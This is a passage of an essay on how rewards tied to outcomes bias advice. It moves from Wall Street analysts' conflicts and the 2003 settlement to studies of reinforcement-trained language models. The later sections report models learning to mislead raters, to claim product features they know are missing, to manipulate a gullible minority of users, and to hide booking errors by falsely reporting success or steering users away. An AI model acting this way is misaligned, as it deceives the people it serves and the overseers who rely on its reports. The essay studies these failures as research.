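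The investors in Michaely and Womack's study corrected too little. Over three days, their reaction to an underwriter's recommendation was 1.7 percentage points smaller than their reaction to an outsider's, but the gap in returns a year later was 18.4 points. The two studies cover different periods and measure the conflict differently, and investors may have become more suspicious as the press reported on it. Investors may also find it easier to correct for a bank's general optimism than for a favour to a particular client.

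Some investors may misjudge a stock even if its price is right. Malmendier and Shanthikumar used trade size to separate individuals from institutions, counting trades under $20,000 as small and those over $50,000 as large. Large traders sold after a "hold" recommendation, while small traders didn't react significantly. Small traders bought about as heavily after "buy" as large traders did after "strong buy". Large traders discounted recommendations further when the analyst's bank was an underwriter for the company, but small traders responded more strongly to changes in those recommendations than to changes by other analysts.

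This is close to the mixed audience that Kartik and colleagues modelled, in which some readers take a report literally and others decode it. Here the analysts published two kinds of report, and the investors who could best detect distortion relied more on the less distorted kind. Ljungqvist and colleagues argue in *Conflicts of Interest in Sell-side Research* that large investors also restrain analysts directly, because analysts depend on these investors for poll ratings and trading commissions. They therefore expect less distortion in reports on companies that large investors watch closely.

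### The 2003 settlement and what changed

In April 2003, ten of the largest Wall Street firms settled charges that they had published optimistic research to win banking clients. They agreed to pay $1.4 billion, some of which funded investor education and research by independent firms. They also had to disclose conflicts of interest in their reports and change how their research departments worked. Two more firms joined in 2004. The agreement, known as the Global Research Analyst Settlement, separated research from investment banking and required a chaperone to monitor every communication between the two departments. Stock exchange and brokerage rules introduced at about the same time had similar aims.

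Kadan, Madureira and colleagues (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations*, studied the combined effect of the reforms. Afterwards, a bank's analysts were no longer more likely to be optimistic about companies the bank did business with, and optimistic recommendations became rarer and more informative. But analysts remained reluctant to issue pessimistic recommendations about their bank's clients, so the reforms seem to have reduced overpraise more effectively than they reduced the withholding of criticism.

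The reforms also made recommendations less informative overall. Neutral and pessimistic recommendations became more common but conveyed less information than before. Part of the reason may be that many firms had meanwhile replaced their five-level rating scale with a three-level one, which analysts can't use to distinguish a good company from an excellent one.

Analysts later found another way to make that distinction, by labelling their favourite recommendations "top picks". *Who Benefits from Analyst "Top Picks"?*, a working paper on the years after the settlement, finds that top picks were more useful to investors than ordinary buy recommendations, although the companies picked were more likely to be banking clients. Bad top picks were more likely to reflect the analyst's strategic aims. Unlike individual investors, institutions could tell good top picks from bad ones.

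Separating research from banking also does not remove other reasons for bias. Ke and Yu (2006) found that analysts biased their earnings forecasts in ways that pleased a company's managers, apparently to get better access to private information. The pattern was the same whether or not the analyst's firm did any investment banking. Similarly, if a developer removed sales from an AI advisor's reward, the advisor might still have a reason to please whoever supplies its data.

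On December 5, 2025, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) agreed to end the settlement's remaining restrictions. According to the SEC, the original judgments provided for new rules to replace the restrictions, and a court had removed or changed some of the restrictions in 2010. The firms based their request partly on Rule 2241, which the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the body that oversees US brokerages, adopted in 2015. The court has since approved the change.

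FINRA's chief executive, Robert Cook, defended the decision in *Time to Move On*. He explains that Rule 2241 bars investment bankers from reviewing draft research, supervising analysts or influencing their pay. Firms can't base an analyst's pay on contributions to investment banking, and analysts can't solicit banking business. The settlement covered only 12 firms, several of which no longer exist, but the rule also applies to more than 250 others. The rule requires barriers between research and banking but lets each firm decide when a chaperone is necessary.

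Arthur Levitt, a former SEC chairman, objected in the *Wall Street Journal* that ending the settlement could corrupt research again, and he stressed the loss of compulsory chaperones. According to Cook, Levitt cited an analyst at a firm outside the settlement who improperly sought work on a planned IPO in 2014. Cook replies that analysts at several firms inside the settlement did the same for that offering, and that FINRA punished both groups under its own rules.

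The example shows that chaperones didn't prevent all misconduct, but FINRA's rules at the time didn't prevent it either, though they let the regulator punish it afterwards. Cook is also defending rules that his own organisation wrote. Kadan and colleagues' results can't resolve the argument. They cover the settlement and the other new rules together, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from the chaperones, which are now optional, and how much from the limits on pay, which remain.

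### From analysts to trained models

The analysts' record supports premise 4, that rewards for an outcome tend to bias reports about it, at least among people. It also shows that the bias can lead to missing reports as well as false ones. How far this applies to a trained model depends on several differences between models and analysts.

Analysts had reputations to protect, and being badly wrong put their jobs at risk even at firms that rewarded optimism. A training reward tied to outcomes includes no similar penalty for being wrong unless the developer adds one. The developer's reputation may suffer when the model gives bad advice, but this changes the model only if the developer traces the complaints to the reward and retrains the model.

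Legal liability also affects a model only through its developer. US analysts now have to attest that their research is truthful and that nobody paid them for a specific recommendation. A model could attach the same statement to every report, but the model itself would face no penalty if the statement were false. A fine could still give the developer a reason to change how it trains the model.

Whether biased advice is sincere matters less for a model than it did for analysts. If an analyst sincerely overrates a client, changing how the bank pays its analysts or separating its departments may not correct the error. If outcome-linked training has made a model's own estimates too optimistic, the reward is still the cause, so changing it before training another version should still help. Sincere bias could be harder to notice, though. If a model tilts only its recommendations, they might not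 match its forecasts, as happened with the underwriters' analysts, while a model that has become optimistic throughout would give consistent forecasts and recommendations.

Readers of AI advice may also have less protection than investors did. An analyst's published recommendation reaches everyone at once, and sceptical institutions help set the price that a trusting individual pays. If the institutions discount the advice correctly, the individual pays roughly what the shares are worth. When someone asks a chatbot which sofa to buy, the conversation is private, and other customers' scepticism does not improve the recommendation or lower the price. The chatbot can also give different advice to trusting and sceptical customers, whereas analysts had to publish one recommendation for both.

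Models are easier to study than analysts in one way, because researchers can rerun them. Nobody could observe the same analyst assessing the same company with and without an underwriting fee at stake, so the studies had to compare different analysts, companies or kinds of report. Each comparison left room for another explanation. A developer can give one model identical facts about a company and change only whether the company is a client. This would measure how the model responds to an incentive mentioned in its instructions. To measure the effect of a training reward, the developer would need a second copy of the model, trained the same way but without that reward.

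## What reinforcement learning has done to models' reports

Premise 4 was that models produce tilted reports during training and that training reinforces them. The most direct tests give a model the same facts and instructions before and after training and compare its reports.

Most of these experiments reward a reaction to the report, such as a high rating, because reactions are quick to collect. The reader is usually another model, which the researchers leave unchanged while they train the advisor. Unlike the readers in theories of cheap talk, this model can't learn to discount what the advisor tells it.

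### Approval from raters

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model better at seeming right than at being right. They trained two small models, now several generations old. One, based on Llama 2, chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The other, based on DeepSeek-Coder, wrote programs.

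Having people rate every output during training would have cost too much, so the training used automatic scores instead. A reward model, trained to predict people's ratings, scored the answers to questions. One version was trained on evaluations of similar arguments, and a more general version was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots' answers. Programs were rewarded for passing the two easiest tests for their problem, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

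People then judged outputs from before and after training. They had three minutes to check an answer against the passage, or ten minutes to read and run a program.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specialised reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
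| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while correctness hardly changed. The question-answering model made up evidence both before and after training, but the evidence was more convincing afterwards. It also argued more consistently for wrong answers and picked out fragments of the passage that seemed to support them. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and some of its wrong programs passed every test the evaluators thought of. The evaluators spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones, so they weren't careless.

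When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct, the models became more accurate and misled people far less. This suggests that the problem was the stand-in for human approval, not reinforcement learning itself.

Later work has cast doubt on the question-answering results. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that it cut the passages to about a tenth of their average length before the advisor read them. By GPT-4o's assessment, the remaining text was too short to settle 86% to 88% of the questions. The advisor therefore seldom had the facts it needed to answer correctly, and the reward model couldn't check its answers because it received no passage.

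Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment with the general reward model. They supplied full passages, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before it answered. Training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, where guessing would score 50%. When they kept the newer model but left the text out again, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the human evaluation or retrain the models in the other two settings. In the programming task, a milder form of the same fault cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions.

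Wen's team replied that they had deliberately limited the reward model's information, because human raters often can't read a whole source either. Many readers are similarly limited, and a board with a one-page summary may have as little information about the underlying facts as this reward model had. But the advisor usually lacked the facts as well, so the experiment mainly shows a model learning to bluff. It is weaker evidence that training teaches a model to withhold information it has.

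### Approval from shoppers

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied an advisor that does have the facts. In their virtual shop, an assistant sees a table of product features, while the shopper sees only the prices and asks about one feature. They compared small Llama models before and after RLHF that rewarded the shopper's immediate satisfaction. The shopper gives the rating right after the conversation, before having a chance to find out what the product lacks.

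The test used 1,200 shopping scenarios, each in three versions. The assistant's table showed that the cheapest product had the feature in one version, showed that the product lacked it in another, and gave no information about it in the third. These are the results for the Llama 3 model.

| What the assistant's table showed | Claimed the feature, before training | Claimed the feature, after training |
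|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Since the three versions are equally common, a shopper who hasn't yet asked should put the chance that the table confirms the feature at one in three. Before training, the assistant's claim that the product has the feature would have raised that chance to 73%. After training, the same claim raises it only to 39%, so the claim is almost worthless as evidence.

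The assistant's bad news remained informative after training. Its statements that a feature was missing matched its table 75% of the time before training and 79% afterwards, but the share of conversations in which it made them fell from 27% to 11%. In Crawford and Sobel's model, reports against the advisor's interest are also the more precise ones.

The model hadn't simply lost track of the facts. Liang and colleagues asked it about the same features in multiple-choice form and treated the probability it gave each answer as its belief. They then measured how closely its claims to shoppers followed those beliefs, using the formula

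index = 1 − |r|,

where r is the correlation between belief and claim. An advisor that praised products without regard to its beliefs would score close to 1. Training raised the index by 0.285, and the researchers concluded that the model had become less committed to reporting the truth, more than it had become confused about it. If so, a developer might catch this kind of bias by comparing what the model tells customers with what it answers when asked directly. A multiple-choice probability is only a rough measure of belief, though.

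The researchers also looked for paltering, which means misleading someone with statements that are literally true, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its high risk. Training increased paltering more than vague wording, empty rhetoric or unsupported claims. Paltering also became more damaging. Before training, paltering in a reply was associated with a drop of 0.49 in the value of the user's eventual choice, on the study's scale and with the other three faults held constant. After training, the drop was 0.89, the largest of the four.

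These counts are less reliable than the figures for false claims. A language model did the labelling, and people who labelled the same kinds of text agreed with one another only slightly more than chance would predict. The language model matched the human majority in 70% to 90% of cases. Its labels also showed much smaller increases in all four faults when the trained models gave advice outside the shop.

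### Users who are open to manipulation

A chatbot talks to one person at a time, so it can adjust its reports to each reader. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed that training can produce this behaviour even when very few users reward it.

The researchers began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which its developer had already trained to behave safely. The model held conversations with simulated users, who gave each conversation the equivalent of a thumbs up or thumbs down. Training made the praised replies more likely and the criticised ones less likely, and the researchers then repeated the process with the updated model. In one setting, users described a temptation, such as drug use, to a chatbot acting as a therapist. Most users preferred sound advice, but a minority gave better ratings when the chatbot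 encouraged them to give in to the temptation.

Even when that minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It recognised them from the personal background at the start of the conversation, which described some users as gullible or dependent on the therapist. The result also held when the background didn't reveal that they were gullible.

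Even a small group of users can change which behavior earns the most reward. Suppose 98% of users give sound advice a thumbs up, worth 1, and encouragement a thumbs down, worth −1, while the other 2% do the reverse. A chatbot that gives everyone sound advice earns an average of 0.98 − 0.02, or 0.96. One that encourages everyone earns −0.96. One that can tell the groups apart and gives each what it prefers earns 1. The extra 0.04 comes entirely from the people it harms, and the ratings from the other 98% don't penalize this behavior.

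In another setting, the reward depended on what the user did after receiving advice. A user who was unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, asked the chatbot and then decided. If the user went ahead, the simulation gave them a good experience, which could raise their ratings for the rest of the conversation. The chatbot learned to leave out the harmful consequences, and many more users went ahead. It learned this selective reporting from the outcome-linked reward, without being instructed to persuade anyone. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the setting is unrealistic, because they built the good experience into it.

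Harmful behaviour also emerged in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. Adding safety examples did little to prevent it, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no difference between the trained models and the original. When only 2% of users were open to manipulation, the trained model's scores were indistinguishable from the original's.

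The researchers also let one of the trained therapist models reason privately before it replied. In this reasoning, the model nearly always defended its harmful advice as good for the user, although its training had included no written reasoning. But written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer, so the researchers don't treat these passages as proof of what the model intended.

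### Sales, votes and engagement

El and Zou rewarded models for winning customers, votes and likes from a simulated audience. In their sales experiment, a model read a real Amazon product description and wrote two sales pitches. GPT-4o-mini played 20 customers with different personalities, who each chose the pitch that made them want to buy. They then trained the model to imitate the pitch that most customers chose. In a second version, they also trained it to predict the customers' comments on both pitches. The instructions told the model to stay true to the product description.

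GPT-4o scored deception by reading the product description and the pitch and judging whether the pitch would probably count as an unfair or deceptive commercial practice. In one example, the original model's pitch didn't mention what a watch case was made of. After training on winning pitches, the model wrote that the case had "high-quality materials", and after training on comments as well, it wrote that the case was silicone, which the product description didn't say.

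| Model and training | Win rate above an even 50% | Deceptive pitches before training | Deceptive pitches after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, winning pitches | +6.3 points | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama, winning pitches and comments | +5.9 points | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, winning pitches | +0.1 points | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, winning pitches and comments | +0.5 points | 0.91% | 1.27% |

The study's best-known result, 6.3% more sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, combines figures from the first two rows. The 6.3% is the trained model's lead over the untrained one in direct contests. The 14.0% is the relative increase from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more deceptive pitches among the 1,024 products tested. When GPT-4o judged the untrained Llama model three times, the measured rate of deception ranged from 1.76% to 2.54%, so the increase is smaller than the variation between judging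 runs. Qwen's deceptive pitches increased proportionally more although its sales barely improved, which is hard to explain as a tradeoff for higher sales.

Results for the other tasks were mixed too. When the reward was likes on social media, the share of Qwen's posts with figures that weren't in the source article rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. Llama's share fell from 7.78% to 5.53%, although it also gained likes. El and Zou repeated the experiments with an audience defined by age, income and similar traits instead of personality. Deceptive sales pitches increased again, by 47% for Llama trained on comments, but invented figures in election speeches no longer increased on average.

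Their strongest evidence concerns whether training with simulated customers produces text that works on people. Real participants preferred the trained Llama model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, nearly the same advantage it had with simulated customers. The evidence on misreporting is weaker and mostly concerns added falsehoods. The test for election speeches and social media posts detected only figures that did not appear in the source, so a post that left out every inconvenient fact would have passed.

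### Rewards for changing people's minds

Some researchers have deliberately trained models to persuade, which shows how an advisor's reports change when its reward depends only on influence. Cheng and You (2025) based their experiment in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* on Kamenica and Gentzkow's theory. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model argued for a claim, and a larger Llama model, acting as the reader, chose its level of agreement from several options. The persuader's reward was the value of the reader's final position minus the value expected without a message, and greater agreement always had a higher value, whether or not the claim was true.

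Reinforcement learning made the small model about as persuasive as much larger ones, and more persuasive with readers it hadn't trained against. Cheng and You asked 45 people to check 149 conversations between other models from the same set-up, and found that the simulated reader generally changed its position in a reasonable direction and by a reasonable amount. Unlike the advisor in the theory, this persuader made no commitment before it learned the facts, and the fixed reader couldn't become more sceptical as the persuader improved.

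In three experiments reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated their agreement with a statement before and after. The researchers used 56,283 of these conversations to train a reward model to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. In later conversations, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and the reward model selected which one to send.

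This method favours the same replies that reinforcement learning would make more common, but it doesn't change the persuader's own weights, so it isn't reinforcement learning in the usual sense. With two open Llama models, it moved people's opinions by a further 2.32 points on a 100-point scale and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. Training the same models to imitate the most persuasive earlier conversations raised accuracy by 4.89 percentage points and had no clear effect on persuasion. The loss of accuracy therefore came from selecting replies for their persuasive effect, not from imitating persuasive conversations.

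People tended to change their minds more when the model made more factual claims, whether or not the claims were accurate, so the false claims may not be what persuaded them. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The most likely explanation for the false claims is that a model pushed to supply many facts runs short of true ones. The most persuasive combinations of model, instructions and training produced 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. That is between six and seven inaccurate claims, compared with about one in the average conversation.

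The model had instructions to argue for one side, so its reports would have been selective before any training. The experiment measures what optimising for influence adds to that bias, and these scores don't measure selective reporting itself.

### Reports on the model's own work

An advisor may also report on its own work, as when a coding agent tells a user whether a job succeeded. Williams and colleagues also built a setting in which a user asked an assistant to book something, such as a flight, and the booking tool returned an error. The user couldn't see the error and tended to give a poor rating if the assistant mentioned it. Through training, the assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it instead kept asking for details as if it hadn't tried to book yet, or suggested that the trip was a bad idea, for instance because of the weather in New York.

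The researchers then used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The assistant stopped claiming false successes, but it talked more users out of booking. This let it avoid admitting the error without telling an outright lie, and was harder for GPT-4o-mini to detect. Filtering out false statements did not prevent misleading true ones, much as analysts could stop covering a company instead of publishing a false rating.

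The training clearly caused this behavior, because the original model hardly ever did it and nothing else changed. By contrast, nobody has traced the unopened files that Smyth and colleagues found to a particular reward. In Feng and colleagues' experiment, admitting a failure couldn't change the reward, and training didn't consistently make admissions more or less common. An assistant seems to learn to hide failures more reliably when admitting them lowers its reward.

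An AI research agent can also run many experiments and choose which to write up. Suppose it tests a useless change to the booking system 20 times, and each test has a 5% chance of showing an improvement by luck. The chance that at least one test looks like a success is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the agent gets a higher reward for reporting an improvement, training will favour reports that present the lucky test and leave out the other 19.

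But an agent that nobody had trained this way could produce the same report. A developer might instruct it to try several versions and write up the best, or a program might automatically choose its best-looking result, as the reward model did with political arguments. To find out whether the training was responsible, researchers would have to give a trained and an untrained agent the same instructions and compare their reports with complete logs of their experiments. None of the studies described here made this comparison with research agents, so the claim that training teaches them to select favourable results remains an inference from simpler cases.

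### From simulated readers to real decisions

Premise 4 holds in these laboratory settings, at least when the reader can't check the facts and the reward depends on how the reader reacts. The shop experiment is the clearest case, because the assistant knew which features were missing and its claims changed a great deal. These experiments don't establish whether a deployed advisor would change in the same way if its developer trained it on real decisions.

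A shopper whose new phone lacks a promised feature may return it, and a reward that counts returns as failed sales would then discourage the false claim. El and Zou point out that real users may know enough to penalise made-up claims that a simulated audience would accept. But a real buyer may never learn about an omission, such as a better product that the assistant didn't mention, so real feedback could reduce lying more than it reduces selective reporting.

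Choosing replies with a reward model may also have less effect on models that developers have already trained extensively. Hackenburg and colleagues found that it made commercial models only 0.63 points more persuasive on average, about a quarter of the gain with open models. They suggest that commercial models produce more uniform replies, which leaves less variety to choose from. Full reinforcement learning could increase persuasiveness more, because each round of training changes the replies that the model is likely to produce in the next.

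Chandna and colleagues reject much of the question-answering evidence, but they accept that optimising for users' feedback has led models in deployed products to mislead people. They consider the evidence much weaker for feedback from paid raters. Carroll worked on both this critique and the study of manipulated users, so the two aren't fully independent.

The systems closest to an advisor trained on real decisions are commercial ones, such as Meta's ad writer and Tannenbaum's sales assistant. The trial at Meta shows that such training can change what real people do, but a higher click-through rate could come from ads that are clearer, more selective about what they tell customers, or both. To find out which, a developer would have to compare the ads from before and after training with everything the advertiser knew about the product, including facts the ads left out that customers would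 have wanted to know.

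## When the rewarded outcome is the decision-maker's own

Sales, votes and ratings can all rise while the people who follow the advice do worse. A developer could try to avoid this by rewarding the advisor based on the outcome for the person it advises. In the launch example, the advisor's reward would be 1 when the company launches a good project, -1 when it launches a bad one, and 0 otherwise. If the board follows the advice, an advisor that recommends every project gets an average reward of -0.4 per project, while one that recommends only the good projects gets 0.3, the highest possible average.

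Such a reward can penalise harmful omissions that no auditor notices, which fact-checking can't do. If the advisor leaves out a fact that would have prevented a bad launch, the launch lowers its reward. Flattery that leads to a bad decision also lowers it, even if the board liked the advice. In the cheap-talk model, this advisor has no bias, and the simulated algorithm in that position learned to share nearly everything it knew.

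### Ratings given after the purchase

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this idea in *RLHS*, using a virtual shop like the one in *Machine Bullshit*. The customer needs one feature, and only the chatbot can see the table of product features. A larger language model plays the customer, talks to the chatbots of two shops and says which shop it preferred. Training then makes the preferred kind of reply more common.

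With immediate feedback, the customer compares the shops right after the conversations, while with hindsight feedback, the customer decides what to buy and learns whether the purchase has the feature before comparing the shops. The simulation determines this result independently of what the chatbot said, so the chatbot can't improve it by describing the product more favourably.

The researchers scored each decision from the customer's point of view. Buying the cheapest suitable product scores 1, and buying a more expensive one scores the cheapest price divided by the price paid. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the feature scores −1. After reinforcement learning on immediate feedback, a Llama 2 chatbot got nearly perfect satisfaction ratings, but its customers' average score was −0.71, worse than if they had bought nothing. With hindsight feedback, the average was +0.18.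 It was still +0.12 when the results were simulated less accurately by the small chatbot's own model.

The researchers then had 200 people shop with one of two Llama 3 chatbots. The purchases were hypothetical, and buyers could keep or return the product once they knew whether it met their needs.

| Result for human shoppers | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained on hindsight feedback |
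|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction afterwards | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score of the decision | −0.16 | +0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who looked only at the first row couldn't have told which chatbot was misleading its customers.

Hindsight training also seems to have reduced false claims, though the paper gives only examples of this, not a count. In one example, the chatbot trained on immediate feedback recommended a $1,010 television and said it had 8K resolution, which its table didn't specify, while the one trained on hindsight recommended a $1,438 television that did have 8K resolution. The effect carried over to tests unrelated to shopping. On one set of questions designed to catch invented answers, a Llama 3 model's accuracy fell from 41% to 38% after training on immediate feedback and rose to 52% after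 training on hindsight.

*Machine Bullshit* supports the finding about immediate feedback, but it has the same lead authors and doesn't test hindsight. None of the other studies described here repeats the hindsight result. The models were also small, and the feedback in training came from a simulated customer, though its preferences matched those of most human participants in all ten scenarios where the researchers compared them.

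### Why developers seldom train on real results

Real results take time and money to collect. *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (2026) describes an advisor that helps an AI agent answer questions. One run of the agent takes about four minutes and costs about a dollar. Training called for eight pieces of advice on each of 1,819 questions, so checking them all would have cost roughly $14,600. The developers instead rewarded advice that resembled a teacher model's. The reward rose from 0.57 to 0.74, but the advisor learned to recommend extracting tables for almost every question, because that choice alone earned two-thirds of the credit available for that part of the advice.

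Real results are also noisy. The reward model that Jiang and colleagues trained on Facebook clicks picked the more successful of two ads only about 57% of the time. Results from games are clearer. *CoupVisor* (2026) trained an advisor for the bluffing card game Coup. When it replaced rewards for individual moves with a reward based on the outcome, the reward rose steadily during training instead of staying flat. The quality of the advisor's advice on when to challenge an opponent still varied widely between tests.

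Users' next messages are a source of hindsight that takes fewer resources to collect. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), a user complains that the assistant ignored an instruction to answer only yes or no. The researchers show the model this complaint, have it reassess its original answer, and then train it against the words that now seem less appropriate. This can correct mistakes that users notice during the conversation, but not omissions they never learn about, such as a cheaper television the assistant didn't mention.

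### What the measured result leaves out

Liang and colleagues report a failure in which a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The $950 and $770 models both had them, but a chatbot trained on hindsight feedback said that only the $950 model did, and the customer bought it. In training, this customer would have learned that the racks were adjustable and would have had no reason to complain about paying $180 too much.

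A different reward could discourage this omission. If the developer set the reward to the value of a suitable dishwasher minus the price paid, conversations that mentioned the $770 model would score higher on average, and training would make them more common. This would work even if no customer knew what they had missed, as long as the chatbot sometimes mentioned the cheaper model. Satisfaction ratings can't reveal the difference if customers are equally happy with either purchase. Customers who buy nothing may provide even less information. In the human study, those customers never found out whether they had passed up a suitable product.

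Looking only at people who acted can also make an advisor too cautious. Suppose 10 projects each have a 95% chance of success and 20 others each have a 70% chance. The company gains 1 from each success and loses 1 from each failure, so all 30 are worth launching.

| Projects the advisor mentions | Expected success rate of launches | Company's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 78% | 17 |
| Only the ten safest | 95% | 9 |

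An advisor rewarded for the success rate would hide 20 good opportunities and nearly halve the company's gain. A reward based on the total gain would remove this incentive.

Some consequences also appear after the developer has stopped measuring. Liang and colleagues prove that feedback reflects a person's true interest more closely when it is given after a longer period of hindsight. Suppose a decision brings a benefit between 0 and 1 each month, and each month counts 10% less than the one before. Feedback based on only the first 12 months could be wrong about the difference between two pieces of advice by up to 2.8 units, out of a possible 10. After 36 months, the error could be at most about 0.2, but few developers would wait three years to train on a conversation.

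Even an accurate measure of decision quality can differ from the decision-maker's interest. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) shows that AI advice can make a rational person's final decision worse by changing how much they investigate for themselves. Suppose a board thinks a project is equally likely to be good or bad and values a correct decision at 1. It can investigate and learn the truth, but doing so reduces its gain by 0.25. Without advice, it investigates, always decides correctly and gains 0.75. With advice that is right 80% of the time, it does better to follow the advice without investigating and gain 0.8 on average. The board is then better off, although it makes the wrong decision a fifth of the time.

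An advisor rewarded only for correct decisions would do better to stay silent and let the board pay for the investigation. The developer could correct this by subtracting the board's costs from the reward, much as Wolczynski and colleagues subtracted a penalty for the effort of dealing with advice.

### Withholding facts for the person's own good

A reward that exactly matches the person's interest doesn't guarantee a full report. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) proves that the best assistant sometimes hides information from a person whose goals it shares.

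In one of their examples, a user chooses between two settings for a program. The wrong setting is worth 0, and the right one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The assistant can show a manual page that gives both values, or a summary that says only which setting is better. The user makes mistakes, but fewer when more is at stake. In a common model of such mistakes, the probability of choosing the right setting is

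1 / (1 + e^(−d)),

where d is how much better the user expects the right setting to be. After reading the summary, the user expects a difference of 4, chooses correctly 98.2% of the time and gains 3.93 on average. After reading the manual page, the user chooses correctly 73.1% of the time when the difference is 1 and 99.9% of the time when it is 7, for an average gain of 3.86. Hiding the stakes helps slightly because it stops the user from being careless about the smaller decision.

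This benefit depends on the numbers. If the right setting were worth 0.5 or 1.5, the manual page would lead to the better average result, 0.77 against 0.73. An assistant therefore must know a lot about how the user makes mistakes to tell whether hiding something will help.

The user also loses information that could matter for another decision. Suppose running the program reduces the user's payoff by 2 units, and the user can choose not to run it. With the manual page, the user runs it only when the right setting is worth 7, and gains 2.50 on average. With the summary, the user always runs it and gains 1.93 on average. An advisor rewarded only for the choice of setting would still prefer the summary.

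An assistant may also hide options because it has no better way to say which ones are good. For example, it might remove incompatible versions from a list of software to install. Emmons and colleagues prove that this kind of hiding is unnecessary if the assistant can freely tell the user what it knows. In practice, explanations take time to read and people can misunderstand them.

Hiding options can also waste what the user knows. In a simulation, users chose among five products, about which they and the assistant knew different things. When users chose almost at random, the best assistant hid four products and in effect made the choice itself. When users were better at choosing, hiding that many did more harm than good. A user who sees only one product also can't correct an assistant that has misjudged what they want.

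### What the user would like to believe

Developers can't easily measure the results of some advice. A voter who asks whether raising the minimum wage reduces employment will probably never learn the answer from personal experience. A developer who wanted to reward advice that benefits this voter might have to rely on how the voter feels about the advice.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, Egorov and Sonin (2026) model an AI that knows more than the person it advises and cares about both accuracy and that person's perceived welfare. The AI therefore tilts its advice towards what the person would like to believe. People who underestimate this incentive mistake the tilt for information, so their political preferences distort their factual beliefs. People who understand the incentive correct for the predictable part of the tilt, but they still learn less because the advice depends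 less on the facts.

A simple example shows how removing the tilt can leave less information. Let x be the policy's true effect and w the effect the user would like it to have. Suppose honest advice would be x + e, where e is a random error, perhaps from unclear wording. An AI that gives equal weight to the truth and the user's wishes instead reports

m = 0.5x + 0.5w + e.

A user who knows the formula and w can subtract 0.5w and double the result to get x + 2e, which removes the tilt but doubles the error. If x and e are normally distributed with the same variance, honest advice removes half of the user's uncertainty about x, measured as variance, while the tilted advice removes only a fifth.

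In Egorov and Sonin's model, better-informed people receive more informative and less biased advice. Distortion matters most when people's preferences and existing beliefs differ, so a supporter of a policy who suspects that it failed may be at greater risk than one who is convinced that it worked. Greater sophistication helps people interpret the AI's messages but can also make those messages worse. Similarly, Kartik and colleagues found that exaggeration grows when fewer readers are credulous.

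Knowing about flattery may not be enough to resist it in a long conversation. In the simulations in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026), a rational user who suspects the chatbot of flattery can still come to believe something false. The user can tell when the chatbot flatters too much, but can be misled when it flatters about as much as they expected.

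Experiments with people are more reassuring. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, asked participants which way they were leaning on a decision before they consulted an AI. The advice was disproportionately sympathetic to their initial leaning, yet on average it made their choices less polarised. This effect was statistically significant in 10 of the 30 tasks, and the opposite effect was significant in only one. Making the AI more sycophantic weakened the depolarising effect, and participants didn't prefer the more sycophantic AI. These results suggest that the useful information in current advice usually outweighs the flattery, although less polarised choices aren't necessarily better ones.

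It is less clear whether hindsight removes the reward for flattery. In *The supply and demand of AI sycophancy*, Caprini, Goldberg and Jimenez Duran (2026) registered an experiment in which 800 Americans rate an AI's answers either before or after learning the correct ones. The AI sometimes agrees with their mistakes. If people still reward agreement after they know the truth, training a model on hindsight ratings could also teach it to flatter. The registration does not include results.

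### Measuring how far advice responds to facts

Egorov and Sonin show that researchers can sometimes measure this tilt by separately varying what users say they want and what they say they already believe. This helps when researchers can't change the facts to see how much the advice changes. They can't, for example, change the true effect of a minimum-wage rise.

A linear example illustrates how this could work. Suppose the AI's average advice is

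m = ax + bw + cp,

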